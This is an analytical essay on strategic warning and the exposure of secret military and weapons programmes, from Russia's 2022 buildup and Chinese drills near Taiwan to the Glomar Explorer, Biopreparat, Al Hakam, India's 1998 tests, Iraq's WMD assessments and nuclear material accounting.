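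The last exercise, Allied Resolve, took Russian troops into Belarus, north of Kyiv. They came from the Eastern Military District, on the other side of Russia, which sent 70 per cent of its land forces in about a month. Muzyka compares the exercise to Šumava in 1968, because both gave foreign troops a reason to be where they would be needed for an invasion. Allied Resolve was due to end on 20 February, but that day Belarus's defence minister announced that the Russian troops would stay.

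Russia also tried to keep people from following the movements. Its security services restricted websites that tracked railway wagons. Bad weather in January also obscured much of the satellite imagery. Moscow twice announced withdrawals, but its total forces near Ukraine increased. Muzyka believes it was also using negotiations to buy time.

By mid-February combat, supply and medical units were leaving their assembly areas for positions near the border, and helicopters were arriving. On 21 February Putin recognised two breakaway regions of Ukraine as independent, and by the 23rd Russia had withdrawn its diplomats. The invasion began the next morning.

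Muzyka concludes that the attack was predictable "in hindsight". Most wars look predictable afterwards, but he had followed the whole build-up from public sources and had written in late November that an attack was a real possibility.

### Why governments disagreed about the same troops

Britain and the United States were convinced that Russia would invade Ukraine months before most of their allies were. The Taipei Times' *THE PHONE CALL* (2026), an investigation based on more than 100 interviews, finds no single secret that convinced them. The troops were the most obvious sign. A British defence intelligence official said it was hard to think of a reason for moving them other than to use them. Intercepted messages never mentioned an invasion, but some concerned actions that made little sense without one. Russia was enlarging its reserves, and pro-Russian groups inside Ukraine seemed to be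 preparing for an invasion. Later, US officials saw supplies of blood moving to the border.

In January more detailed plans reached Washington. They included a landing at Hostomel, the assassination of President Volodymyr Zelensky, and lists of Ukrainians to intern or kill. Few Russians knew about the plan, but one US official said so much of it leaked because "enough things had to happen that it was very difficult to hide."

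France, Germany and Ukraine thought Russia's buildup was a bluff meant to frighten Kyiv into concessions, not an exercise. A bluff is harder to rule out than an exercise, because a government that is bluffing will pay for expensive preparations to make its threat credible, and it wants the other side to see them. Expensive preparations are therefore much better evidence against an exercise than against a bluff.

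Secret preparations are better evidence of a planned attack than visible ones, such as a large tank force, which can also be used to frighten an opponent. A secret list of people to arrest can't serve that purpose unless someone leaks it. The intercepts were therefore probably better evidence than the satellite images. They were not conclusive, because general staffs write plans for wars that never happen, and a careful bluffer might plant documents for spies to find.

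In another invented example, two analysts agree about the evidence but start with different estimates of the chance of an attack. Both expect an unusually large force before 80 per cent of attacks, in 60 per cent of bluffs and in 10 per cent of exercises. For blood supplies their figures are 70, 20 and 5 per cent, and for secret arrest lists 50, 5 and 1 per cent. Both start with a 60 per cent chance of an exercise, but one gives a bluff 30 per cent and an attack 10 per cent, while the other gives them 39 and 1 per cent. If the three signs are independent, their estimates of an attack change as follows.

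| Evidence so far | First analyst | Sceptical analyst |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1% |
| Unusually large force | 25% | 3% |
| Blood supplies as well | 59% | 10% |
| Secret arrest lists as well | 94% | 54% |

After the first two signs, the two analysts still disagree widely, though neither has made a mistake. The British official described the actual disagreement among the allies in much the same way, saying that the French and Germans had started from "Why would he?" and the British from "Why wouldn't he?" France's ambassador in Kyiv, Etienne de Poncins, agreed that the allies had the same facts about the troops and differed over "what was in Putin's head".

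The third sign narrows the two analysts' disagreement the most, but the allies often received that kind of intelligence without being told its source. One European foreign minister reminded the US secretary of state of having believed the Americans about Iraq in 2003. A government that suspects the report is wrong will assign it a ratio much closer to 1.

The sceptics also had evidence for their view. Piotr Krawczyk, who headed Poland's foreign intelligence service, recalled that the troops in Belarus were mostly new recruits who "lacked ammunition, fuel, leadership and training." This is hard to reconcile with the ammunition British officials had noticed there, though he and they may have been describing different units or different months. Poland thought the force was meant to distract from a smaller attack in the east. Others pointed out that Russia had too few troops near Ukraine to hold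 the country if even a tenth of the population fought.

These were sensible points about what an invasion would need, but an attacker's preparations depend on the resistance it expects. According to a Western service, Moscow expected only about 10 per cent of Ukrainians to resist. An army that expects to be welcomed may not bring much fuel, so analysts who wait for adequate preparations will miss an attacker who prepares badly.

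French military intelligence correctly thought an invasion would have a "monstrous cost", but doubted that Putin would invade. Washington and London were right that he would invade, but expected him to win quickly. Each side's mistake may have helped it reach its correct conclusion. If the Americans had realised how badly the invasion would go, they would have had another reason to doubt that Putin would try it.

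Estonia's foreign intelligence service did not share the scepticism of some other European services. It said Russian forces would be ready for a full-scale operation from the second half of February and would then need only a political decision. Nobody could predict the date much more precisely. US and allied officials suggested 20 January and then 16 February, but both passed without an attack. RUSI's *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal* records that critics used the repeated public warnings to accuse Washington of crying wolf. As in 1968, the signs could show when an army was ready but not when its leaders would order an attack. Grabo thought that order usually needed to go out only a few hours beforehand.

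Zelensky also played the danger down because he feared that talk of war would cause a panic and wreck the economy, possibly achieving Putin's aims for him. That was a good reason to avoid public warnings, but a weaker one to avoid quiet military preparation, some of which Ukrainian commanders undertook without his knowledge. Even the sceptical analyst's estimate of 10 per cent was a high risk of an attack on the capital.

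### Notice of exercises under the Vienna Document

Governments can make exercises easier to interpret by announcing them to one another in advance. In Europe they do this under the Vienna Document, a set of political commitments first adopted in 1990 by what is now the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which includes Russia, Ukraine and the NATO countries. The main rule, as summarised by Kenton White of the University of Reading, is that a state hosting an exercise of more than 9,000 personnel must notify the others 42 days ahead. An earlier agreement, signed in Stockholm in 1986, set the threshold at 13,000 personnel or 300 tanks.

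The current version of the Vienna Document dates from 2011. It also sets notification thresholds for tanks, artillery and other equipment, and a lower threshold of 3,000 troops for landings by sea or air. If an exercise involves at least 13,000 troops, the host must also invite observers. A state can ask another to explain unusual military activity and should get an answer within 48 hours.

Advance notification makes a large unannounced exercise suspicious in itself. It also gives observers a stated size, place and end date to compare with what happens. An attacker can still use an announced exercise as cover, but must then choose the dates six weeks ahead or visibly depart from them.

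The rules make an exception for exercises that a government orders without warning its own troops, to test their readiness. The government need not notify other states until the troops start moving, or invite observers unless the activity lasts more than 72 hours. The exception has a legitimate purpose, because an alert announced 42 days ahead would not test readiness. But a state can also avoid giving advance notice just by calling its exercise a snap check. Moscow's description of the April 2021 deployment conveniently fitted the exception.

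A state can also claim to be under the Vienna Document's limits. Russia said Allied Resolve would not exceed them. Muzyka's estimate of 20 to 25 battalion tactical groups in Belarus implies at least 12,000 soldiers, even at 600 to a group, and NATO expected about 30,000. Ukraine used the document's procedure for unusual military activity in February 2022 and got no satisfactory answer. The document sets no penalty for this. A refusal to answer is still informative, because a government with a harmless explanation could usually give it easily.

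The document now does little to regulate relations between Russia and NATO. States have not agreed on a new version since 2011, and Russia stopped supplying its annual military data in 2023. Observation has also become selective. *Tales of the Unexpected*, an essay on Russia's use of surprise, notes that observers could not attend some of the naval manoeuvres in Zapad-2025, or drills held close to Poland and Lithuania.

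### Taiwan in late 2026

China is not in the OSCE and has no similar duty to tell Taiwan, which it claims as its territory, about its exercises. Its forces operate around the island almost every day. Semafor, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that five or six Chinese warships are nearly always nearby. In 2025 Taiwan's defence ministry recorded 3,764 Chinese flights, about ten a day, into its air defence identification zone, where it asks aircraft to identify themselves. That was 22.4 per cent more than in 2024, according to CSIS's *Tracking China’s Increased Military Activities in the Indo-Pacific in 2025*. Flights declined in 2026, at least until November.

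Taiwan's armed forces have started to prepare for a Chinese exercise that turns into an attack. From 22 to 26 June 2026 they practised moving quickly from peacetime to wartime readiness. *Amid PLA pressure, Taiwan starts drill to simulate rapid deployment* (Chung, 2026) describes army, navy and air force units taking up tactical positions, guarding infrastructure and testing their command and supply systems. The defence minister, Wellington Koo, said the forces had to verify they could respond at once (The Straits Times, *Taiwan says warning time for any China attack is shortening*). Beijing's Taiwan Affairs Office accused the island's ruling party of "malicious intent to seek independence by force".

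Koo's claim is plausible for some kinds of attack. Warning time depends heavily on where the attacker's forces already are. In 1977, with Soviet divisions stationed in central Europe, British intelligence expected two weeks' warning of an attack on NATO, and possibly only 48 hours. As the Warsaw Pact fell apart around 1990, NATO officials expected 40 to 50 days. China's ships, by contrast, have moved closer to Taiwan, and a navy that is always nearby does not need to assemble there before attacking.

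In July CNA's *‘Extraordinary confluence’* (2026) reported that analysts thought Beijing was trying to make a wider range of operations routine. That autumn an argument began over whether one of them was routine. On 14 October the Chinese navy announced that its aircraft carrier Liaoning would train in the western Pacific. By 29 October a Taiwanese official had counted more than 50 Chinese navy and other government vessels between southern Japan and the Philippines, according to Reuters' *Taiwan flags ‘obvious’ threat from 50 Chinese vessels* (2026). On 3 November Joseph Wu, the secretary-general of Taiwan's National Security Council, published a map and put the number above 100. The same day Taiwan reported 49 Chinese military aircraft in 24 hours, the most that year. ABC Color's *China mantiene desplegados más de cien buques en el Pacífico occidental* (2026) reported 122 flights in the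 first days of November, more than half the total for October.

China had announced and named its previous four major exercises aimed at Taiwan, but not this deployment. Freedom Bunker's *China Rehearses Taiwan Blockade In Unannounced Naval War Drill* (2026) quotes Jackson Karas of the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, who argued that it was a single large exercise simulating the isolation of Taiwan. He cited naval groups between Taiwan and the American base at Guam, a closer ring of ships around Taiwan, and unusual coordination between three of China's regional commands. He thought Beijing may have wanted the deployment to look routine, and to show that it could move quickly from peacetime operations to combat, leaving less time for detection.

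A senior Taiwanese security official made a similar case in AsiaOne's *China stages unannounced Pacific drills in 'silent intimidation' of Taiwan, officials say* (2026), and said the ships had practised attacks on other militaries and on cities. By 13 November about 70 vessels remained inside the first island chain, the line from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines and Borneo. This figure isn't directly comparable with Wu's because his also covered waters east of the chain.

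Beijing denies that there was anything to announce. *PLA's 'silent drills' around Taiwan region* (2026), an editorial in the state-backed Global Times, calls the activity normal and lawful, and notes that the defence ministry had described the Liaoning's training as part of its annual schedule. It argues that China's military alone decides whether to publicise an exercise. It also says that Chinese operations are changing from occasional concentrated exercises to an "around-the-clock, regularized presence", and that named drills had let Taipei get used to a familiar routine. The editorial presents this constant presence as a way to deter independence and reduce miscalculation, but it also makes changes harder to notice. On this point, Beijing's description of its activity agrees quite closely with Taiwan's complaint.

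Yang (2026), in *What China's Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn't*, doubts that the surge was one coordinated exercise and thinks several overlapping operations are more likely. A foreign intelligence source told Reuters that China usually drills late in the year, when the weather is calmer. If Yang is right, the total of 100 ships is little help in judging whether China was preparing for a blockade, because it combines vessels with different jobs. Coordination between the three commands would be better evidence, but outsiders have to infer it mainly from where the ships sailed. All the participants also have an interest in how others see the episode. Taiwan's government is trying to raise defence spending to 5 per cent of GDP, and Beijing wants other countries to treat its patrols as ordinary.

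An invasion would require much more than the warships, coast guard vessels and aircraft that Taipei reported, because China would have to carry an army across at least 130 kilometres of sea and keep it supplied under fire. John Culver, a former CIA analyst of the Chinese military, argued in 2022 that preparations on this scale would be visible months ahead. He expected China to increase missile production, stop discharging soldiers at the end of their service, stockpile essential goods and protect its money abroad from sanctions. These steps are expensive, and several would disrupt civilian life, so they should rarely accompany an exercise. Muzyka similarly thinks satellites and social media would expose any large Russian build-up near NATO, even one completed in two months.

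The argument is weaker for a blockade or a sudden missile strike. Neither requires China to load an army onto ships, and many of the forces for a blockade are already at sea on an ordinary day. Taiwan might get months of warning before an invasion but only hours or days before a blockade.

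## Secret programmes with a civilian explanation

An army on exercise eventually has to attack or go home, but a secret factory can operate under the same civilian explanation for decades. Observers therefore have years to check that explanation against the factory's daily dealings with the outside world.

A civilian purpose plausibly explains how a secret plant looks. A medicines factory and a biological weapons plant both need laboratories, guards, scientists and imported equipment, so an outsider who sees these learns little about which kind of plant it is.

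Quantities are harder to explain away, because a real factory buys materials in proportion to what it makes, sells the product, and employs roughly as many people as the work takes. Suppose an owner says that a plant makes 10,000 tonnes of animal feed a year. At 20 tonnes a lorry, that is 500 loads, or about two every working day. If an observer sees only two a week, the plant is shipping about a fifth of what its owner claims and may be doing something else. Someone looking for a disguised data centre could similarly compare a building's electricity use with what its stated purpose would need.

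This comparison produces false alarms, because factories that are new, badly run or dependent on subsidies also make much less than they should. A state that is willing to pay can also run the cover business properly, but the business then takes money and floor space from the secret work.

### The Hughes Glomar Explorer

In March 1968 the Soviet submarine K-129, which carried three nuclear missiles, sank in the Pacific about 1,560 miles northwest of Hawaii. The Soviet navy searched for it and gave up, but American intelligence located the wreck, and in 1969 the CIA set up a special staff to raise it from 16,500 feet. According to the agency's own history, summarised in *Project Azorian* (Aid, Burr and Blanton, 2010), its engineers concluded that the only feasible method was to lift the submarine from a purpose-built ship. They could not hide the ship, because it had to go through a commercial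 yard in Pennsylvania and the port of Long Beach and then spend weeks in the open ocean.

The CIA's cover story was that the Hughes Glomar Explorer belonged to billionaire Howard Hughes, who would use it to mine manganese nodules, lumps of metal ore on the deep seabed. Mining explained the ship's odd equipment. According to Marine Technology News, several companies were starting to explore for nodules at the time, and a mining ship would also lower heavy machinery on a long string of pipe and raise it again.

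Having Hughes as the owner explained why outsiders could find out so little about the project. A May 1974 memo to Henry Kissinger, quoted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, noted that Hughes was the sole stockholder, had enough money and "habitually operates in secrecy". It added that press stories about him already ranged from truth to complete fiction. Shareholders in a public company would have asked when the ore would arrive. Later reports put the project's cost as high as 500 million dollars. Most mining firms would have been unlikely to risk that much on an untried business, but people expected strange ventures from Hughes.

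The cover convinced people well outside the Soviet navy. According to ADST (2016), an archive of American diplomats' recollections, it affected the international negotiations over the law of the sea. The cover also exposed the project to ordinary business problems. In November 1973 a strike by a marine engineers' union disrupted the fitting-out at Long Beach, and CIA officials worried that they would miss the ten weeks of summer weather the mission needed.

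The ship reached the wreck on 4 July 1974, and two Soviet naval vessels watched it almost continuously for nearly 14 days. The mission director feared that the Soviets might land a helicopter, so he ordered his crew to stack crates on the deck. Invention & Technology's *Top Secret* reports that somebody had sent the Soviet embassy an anonymous warning. The Soviet crews still did not realise they were watching a salvage operation. In early August the ship raised part of the submarine, but the rest broke off and fell back.

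The Soviet navy did not know where its submarine, K-129, lay, so it could learn little from the ship's position, which would otherwise have been the best clue. Salvage at that depth would also have seemed very unlikely to anyone who considered it. *The Glomar Explorer* (2012), a review in the CIA's journal, gives the previous record for raising a ship as 245 feet, and K-129 lay nearly 70 times deeper. There was also no established seabed mining industry to compare the ship with. A working mining ship would presumably move over the seabed and return with ore. The Glomar Explorer stayed at one site for about five weeks, but a ship testing new equipment might do that too.

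The cover failed on land, after burglars broke into the offices of Hughes's Summa Corporation in June 1974, shortly before the ship sailed. They stole secret documents, one of which connected Hughes with the CIA and the ship. According to the CIA's *The Exposing of Project AZORIAN*, the agency turned to the FBI, which enlisted the Los Angeles police, and their search attracted reporters. The agency's director, William Colby, persuaded editors to hold the story for a while. The Los Angeles Times broke it in early February 1975, and the columnist Jack Anderson broadcast the details nationally on 18 March. By late June a Soviet ship was guarding the wreck, and the White House cancelled a second attempt. The mining cover story had lasted a little over three years from the start of construction.

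### Biopreparat

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and production of biological weapons and came into force three years later. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), a Federation of American Scientists notice of a book by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, points out that the country was beginning a massive expansion of its programme at that time. Much of the new work went to an organisation called Biopreparat. Ken Alibek, its first deputy chief from 1988 to 1992, describes it in *Biohazard* as a state pharmaceutical agency whose main job was to develop and produce weapons. He counts more than forty sites in Russia and Kazakhstan.

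Biopreparat presented itself to outsiders as a maker of medicines and vaccines, and it did make some. Western satellites could photograph its institutes, but a laboratory that studies a disease to cure it looks much like one that studies it for a weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention provided no inspectors. Comparing the agency's purchases with its output of medicine might have revealed something, but the figures were held by a closed state that owned the factories, the suppliers and most of the customers.

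One public clue was a 1979 outbreak of anthrax in the city of Sverdlovsk, which killed at least 64 people. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory, while Moscow blamed contaminated meat until President Boris Yeltsin admitted the leak in the 1990s. The laboratory belonged to the army rather than Biopreparat, so even analysts who were right about Sverdlovsk learned little from it about the supposedly civilian institutes.

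In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of those institutes, defected to Britain. According to the Federation of American Scientists, his account showed that the Soviet effort was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. Alibek defected in 1992 and gave more detail. Western governments had already suspected that the Soviet Union was breaking the convention, so the cover mainly hid the programme's size, which it did for about fifteen years.

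A witness can say what a building is for, which photographs often don't show. A defecting institute director knows what his superiors ordered and why, but he also has reasons to exaggerate, because he needs asylum and wants his hosts to value him. Alibek's arrival helped because he had seen the organisation from its headquarters rather than from one institute. Western officials already knew Pasechnik's story by then, so Alibek was not a fully independent check.

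Large programmes are especially vulnerable to witnesses. The Federation estimates that 1,000 to 2,000 Biopreparat scientists were experts on deadly pathogens. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people knew the real purpose and that each had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of escaping abroad and revealing it. The chance that at least one would do so is about 10 per cent in a single year and 78 per cent over fifteen years. The Soviet authorities kept the real rate low by restricting travel and by telling many employees only what their own job required, but they could not reduce it to zero while directors still had to go abroad.

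### Al Hakam

In the late 1980s Iraq built a plant at Al Hakam, southwest of Baghdad, to produce biological weapons agents. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq told United Nations inspectors that the plant was for single-cell protein, an animal feed made from microbes. The claim had some basis, because Iraq already had a single-cell protein facility at Al Taji, north of Baghdad. UNMOVIC (2005), the second of the UN's two inspectorates for Iraq, records a proposal, made by the end of 1986, to attach the Al Taji facility to the weapons programme.

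The first inspectorate, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), had far better access to Iraq than anyone ever had to Biopreparat. UNMOVIC (2006) calls UNSCOM's rights to visit sites, question staff and read documents unprecedented. At Al Hakam, its inspectors saw equipment that could make feed and more security than a feed plant should need. This was suspicious, but it did not prove that the plant was for weapons. From 1991 to 1995 Iraq denied that it had ever had a biological weapons programme.

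The inspectors made progress by looking at what Iraq had bought. Bacteria need nutrients to grow, and laboratories buy these as a product called growth media. Hospitals use it to identify infections, and Iraq said that it had imported the material for its hospitals. To test this claim, the inspectors needed records of what foreign companies had sold to Iraq, a count of what was still in storage and an estimate of what the hospitals used. The comparison is simple:

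unexplained amount = imports − remaining stock − plausible civilian use

The Commission calculated that Iraq had imported nearly 40 tonnes of growth media, mostly in 1988, while its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. That was enough to supply them for about two centuries, but the material keeps for only a few years. It also arrived in large drums, whereas hospital laboratories buy it in small packs. *The Nature and Amounts of Iraq's Stored BW Material Remain Unresolved*, part of a US Senate report, quotes the Commission's conclusion that such quantities had "no civilian utility" given Iraq's limited biotechnology industry. On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had used growth media to produce two biological agents in bulk.

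The gap was so wide that a rough estimate of hospital use was enough. Even if the hospitals had used ten times as much as estimated, the imports would have lasted them twenty years. Smaller gaps need statistical analysis, which nuclear inspectors have developed furthest. The comparison showed that the hospital explanation was false, but the inspectors still had to find out where the material had gone, and better figures would not have helped with that.

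Iraq gave two explanations for what remained missing but could substantiate neither. It said that failed production runs had used up a large amount and that thieves had taken some from Al Hakam and other sites. Theft from a heavily guarded weapons plant is possible but hard to believe.

This case also had a witness, but he came forward only after the admission. Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan in August 1995. Iraq then conceded that it had put biological agents into weapons, which it had still denied in July. The animal-feed story had withstood inspections for about four years. The UN destroyed the plant in 1996.

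### India's nuclear tests of 1998

India prepared its 1998 nuclear tests at Pokhran, the desert range where it had tested a nuclear device in 1974. American analysts knew the site well and expected to see soldiers and vehicles there, so India needed no civilian explanation for the preparations.

American intelligence had caught India preparing for a nuclear test once before, in late 1995, when satellites picked up some rather unclear signs. Burr (2013) published e-mails in which American officials puzzle over cables that seem to change shape from one photograph to the next, and call the evidence "clear as mud". The American ambassador, Frank Wisner, showed a satellite photograph to a senior Indian official and warned that a test would backfire, and India did not test.

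The protest also showed India which signs the analysts looked for. *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test* (Clark, 2021), which relies partly on press accounts, describes how the work in 1998 avoided those signs. Crews worked at night and returned heavy equipment to its usual parking places by dawn, and visiting scientists wore army fatigues. India also used deep shafts its engineers had dug in 1981 and 1982, according to the Indian defence magazine FORCE, so there was less digging for satellites to see.

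India's new government, under Atal Bihari Vajpayee of the Hindu nationalist BJP, had promised in its election manifesto to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons". But Best (1998), in *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests*, reports that Indian leaders privately told American officials that no hasty step was likely and that a full review of security policy was under way. Some of the Indian officials who gave such assurances may have believed them, because very few people knew about the plan.

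On 11 May India announced that it had tested nuclear weapons. The CIA asked David Jeremiah, a retired admiral, to find out why the United States had received no warning. His report is still secret, but he described its main findings at a press conference on 2 June (transcript in CIA 1998). He first blamed a shared assumption among American officials that Indian politicians would soften their promises once in office, as Western politicians often do. The officials also could not see why India would risk the economic penalties. *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb* (Richelson 2006) reproduces a CIA paper of 13 April which suggested that no change in nuclear policy was imminent.

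Too few people were looking at the photographs. Jeremiah said that only one analyst was regularly assigned to the task and that a lot of imagery ended up "on the cutting room floor". For his review, ten analysts spent about five days re-examining the evidence and, with hindsight, could piece together signs that something was happening. According to one account on the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the analyst responsible for the site apparently noticed suspicious activity about six hours before the tests and was waiting for a colleague's review when India announced them.

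The range's history made those signs less informative. Jeremiah pointed out that much of the activity satellites saw in 1995 and 1996 had also occurred earlier in the decade and continued afterwards, even though India had tested only twice in about 24 years. An analyst relying only on that record would have put the chance of a test in any given month below 1 per cent, but the record was set under other Indian governments. Burr reports that Vajpayee authorised test preparations during his 13 days in office in 1996, which was much better evidence of what he would do in 1998 than the number of lorries at Pokhran.

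It is uncertain how much the deception contributed to the surprise. Clark thinks India also drew satellites away by staging what looked like preparations for a ballistic missile test at Chandipur, more than a thousand miles away. Jeremiah, who had access to the secret record, said he "wouldn't give too much credence" to that report. Asked how much of the surprise was an American failure and how much an Indian success, he answered "about equal". There is some reason to give the American failure more weight. Richelson notes that the official reviews of the missed tests in 1974 and 1998 are strikingly similar, and the earlier one blamed low priority and poor communication between agencies. India also achieved surprise in 1974, before it had Wisner's photograph to learn from.

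Jeremiah believed the 1995 protest had probably prevented a test, so revealing the evidence may well have been worth it. But an observer who reveals an indicator should expect it to be weaker the next time and start looking for others. He recommended, among other things, bringing in outside experts when a country's government changes and asking some analysts to argue for the less likely conclusion. He did not think a warning in 1998 would have stopped India.

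### How the four covers failed

All four covers survived observation from a distance, at least while the operations most depended on them. The durations in the table are rounded and are not all measured from the same kind of event.

| Case | Explanation | What outside observers made of it | What ended the cover | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glomar Explorer | Deep-sea mining | Soviet crews watched for two weeks without recognising a salvage | A burglary and press reports | 3 years from the start of construction |
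| Biopreparat | Civilian medicines | Western agencies greatly underestimated the programme | Defectors | 15 years |
| Al Hakam | Animal feed | Inspectors were suspicious but could not prove a weapons purpose | Import records | 4 years of inspections |
| Pokhran | Normal activity at a test range | Analysts gave no warning | The tests themselves | 1 month |

Documents and people exposed the three longer covers, because they can reveal an activity's purpose, which photographs seldom do. In the most striking case, Al Hakam, inspectors stood inside the plant and still learned more from sales records. But they could get those records only because Iraq had bought from foreign companies. The Soviet Union could supply much of Biopreparat from its own economy, which probably helps to explain why its cover lasted longest even though far more people were involved.

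India's cover was perhaps the weakest of the four, but it also had to last the shortest time. According to a chronology on the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the scientists told Vajpayee in April that they could test 30 days after a decision. Defections and audits rarely happen that fast, so only satellites, intercepted messages or a very well-placed spy could have given warning. A short operation can use a weaker cover than a plant that has to produce for a decade, because the plant's cover must withstand audits and disloyal employees.

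### What is missing from the record

These four cases are known because their covers failed or, in India's case, because the operation ended in an explosion that India announced. The list leaves out covers that are still working, so it makes covers look weaker than they are.

The effect can be large. If observers expose 90 per cent of 50 secret programmes with weak covers and 10 per cent of 50 with strong covers, the historical record will contain 45 weak covers and 5 strong ones. A historian who reads it will find that every known cover failed and that nine out of ten were weak, although half of all the programmes had strong covers and most of those are still secret.

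Which programmes become public also depends on political events. Historians know about Al Hakam because Iraq lost a war and had to admit inspectors, and much of what they know about Biopreparat came out as the Soviet Union was collapsing. The American press exposed the Glomar Explorer. Governments that win their wars, stay in power and control their newspapers are probably underrepresented among the known cases. Defectors and leaked documents may also look so effective partly because the covers they broke are the ones people can read about.

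The public record also omits some failed covers, because an intelligence service that has seen through one may keep quiet so that it can go on watching. Nobody outside these services can say whether this undercount offsets the omission of secret programmes that no one has found.

Mistaken suspicions are also missing from the historical record. If an agency wrongly decides that a dairy is a weapons plant, usually nobody gets inside to check, and the suspicion stays in a file. This makes the false alarm rate as hard to estimate from history as the detection probability. The main exception is Iraq in 2003, where an invasion gave investigators access to nearly everything.

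### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

Before the American-led invasion of March 2003, US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. In 2005 a presidential panel, the WMD Commission, found that the agencies had been "dead wrong in almost all" of their pre-war judgements, according to the Arms Control Association.

The agencies were applying what they had learned from Al Hakam, where Iraq had claimed for four years that the plant was civilian until import records exposed the lie. When Iraq tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, most of the agencies concluded that they were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. OnTheIssues (2005) reproduces the Commission's finding that this was an error and the tubes were for conventional rockets. According to the Wilson Center's *The WMD Commission Report*, analysts had taken the high price Iraq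 paid as a sign of a nuclear purpose. But a country under sanctions may have to pay high prices for many ordinary goods.

Walter Slocombe, one of the commissioners, gave another example, in which analysts mistook more frequent photography for growing activity. They had linked a type of truck to Iraq's chemical weapons, and it was appearing in more and more photographs because the United States was taking pictures more often. If such a truck is present 30 per cent of the time, 10 photographs will show it about 3 times and 40 photographs about 12 times, even though activity has not changed. Dividing the sightings by the number of photographs would have removed the trend, but the analysts would still not have known whether the trucks had anything to do with chemical weapons.

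Slocombe's broader complaint was that analysts had not asked what Iraq would look like without any weapons programmes. They had considered only the numerator of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if Iraq had such programmes. An Iraq without them would still have imported chemicals, guarded its factories, obstructed foreigners and had factories that did not produce what they should. *Working of dual-use sanctions*, an article in Dawn, describes an Iraqi dairy whose output fell from 80 tons a day in 1990 to 5, because sanctions kept out supplies that might have had a military use. One of its managers complained that "nearly everything we need is dual-use". The dairy was real, but sanctions had made it look like a front by the test that a plant should produce what its stated business would, so the test was useless for it.

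UNSCOM's final report listed some of Iraq's growth media as unaccounted for, and the American intelligence estimate of 2002 noted that Iraq still could not prove its claims about losses and theft. This gap was much weaker evidence than the 1995 gap between enormous imports and a tiny civilian need. The material had passed through a secret programme whose managers destroyed weapons and documents without witnesses after the war, so the records were likely to be incomplete whether or not Iraq had kept anything.

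The burden of proof made matters worse. UN inspectors could check Iraq's declarations about the years before 1998 against purchases and remaining stocks. For the period after they left that year, Iraq declared that it had done nothing forbidden, and UNMOVIC replied that this declaration needed supporting evidence. That is a reasonable rule for inspectors, but a government can document what it destroyed far more easily than it can prove that it started nothing. Clark's advice from the Indian case, to look for signs of the opposite intention whenever a government gives an assurance, has the same problem. Iraq's denials in 2002 were largely true, but analysts who looked for evidence against them found plenty because of sanctions, Iraq's earlier lies and dual-use trade.

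Witnesses could also be unreliable. The claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons plants was based mainly on the account of an Iraqi refugee in Germany, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. American intelligence officers had not been able to question him properly before the war. By contrast, the British specialists who assessed Pasechnik's story had talked to him at length, and another senior official from Pasechnik's organisation later supported his account.

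The Carnegie Endowment's *WMD in Iraq* argues that the extent of Iraq's nuclear and chemical threat was largely knowable in 2002. The nuclear programme had been dismantled, with no convincing signs of revival, and Iraq seemed to be preserving civilian chemical facilities that it could convert later, rather than making chemical weapons. The report found the biological threat much more uncertain. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group (2004), the American-led team that searched the country, examined Iraq's home-made growth media. It thought Iraq meant to resume biological weapons work one day, but it found no direct evidence that Iraq had used the media to produce anthrax after 1991.

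## Nuclear diversion and testing below the limits of measurement

Iraq's missing growth media were hard to interpret because the records were poor. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem even in plants with excellent records, because no instrument measures plutonium exactly. A plant that processes tonnes of it will almost always appear to have gained or lost some over a year, and this measurement error can be larger than the few kilograms a bomb needs.

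Underground nuclear tests can be hard to detect for much the same reason. Small earthquakes and quarry blasts shake the ground every day, and the signal from a weak enough explosion looks like theirs. For both diversion and testing, though, the observer can estimate how large a violation has to be to be detectable.

### Material unaccounted for

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants to check that states are not using their material for weapons. One of its main tools is the material balance, a comparison of what entered a site with what left it and what remains. The difference is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

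MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The first three terms give the amount of material the plant should have, and the last is the amount the operator finds when it takes inventory, so a positive MUF is an apparent loss. If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and finds 580 kg at the end, its MUF is 20 kg.

A glossary from the U.S. Department of Energy distinguishes between plants that handle items and plants that handle bulk material. An operator can count the sealed fuel assemblies in a store, so the material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero, and any other figure needs investigating. A nonzero MUF is expected at a plant that dissolves fuel or mixes powders, because scales and chemical analyses are slightly inaccurate and some material stays in pipes or goes out with the waste.

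Inspectors therefore need to know how large the MUF would normally be if nobody had taken anything. They combine the errors in the four terms into one standard error, σ. If the errors are independent, σ² is the sum of the four squared errors. An honest plant's MUF then varies around zero in a bell curve, and the inspectors raise an alarm when

MUF > z × σ

The false alarm rate depends on z. A z of 1.645 gives a rate of 5 per cent, because 5 per cent of a bell curve lies more than 1.645 standard errors above its centre.

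If somebody diverts an amount M, the whole curve moves up by M. The chance that the MUF passes the alarm level becomes

detection probability = Φ(M/σ − z)

where Φ is the normal distribution function, which gives the share of a bell curve lying below a given point. For a given false alarm rate, the result depends only on the ratio of M to σ. At Al Hakam the unexplained imports were so large that rough figures were enough, but a plutonium plant may need extremely good ones, as might a balance of a data centre's computing.

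### Eight kilograms out of eight tonnes

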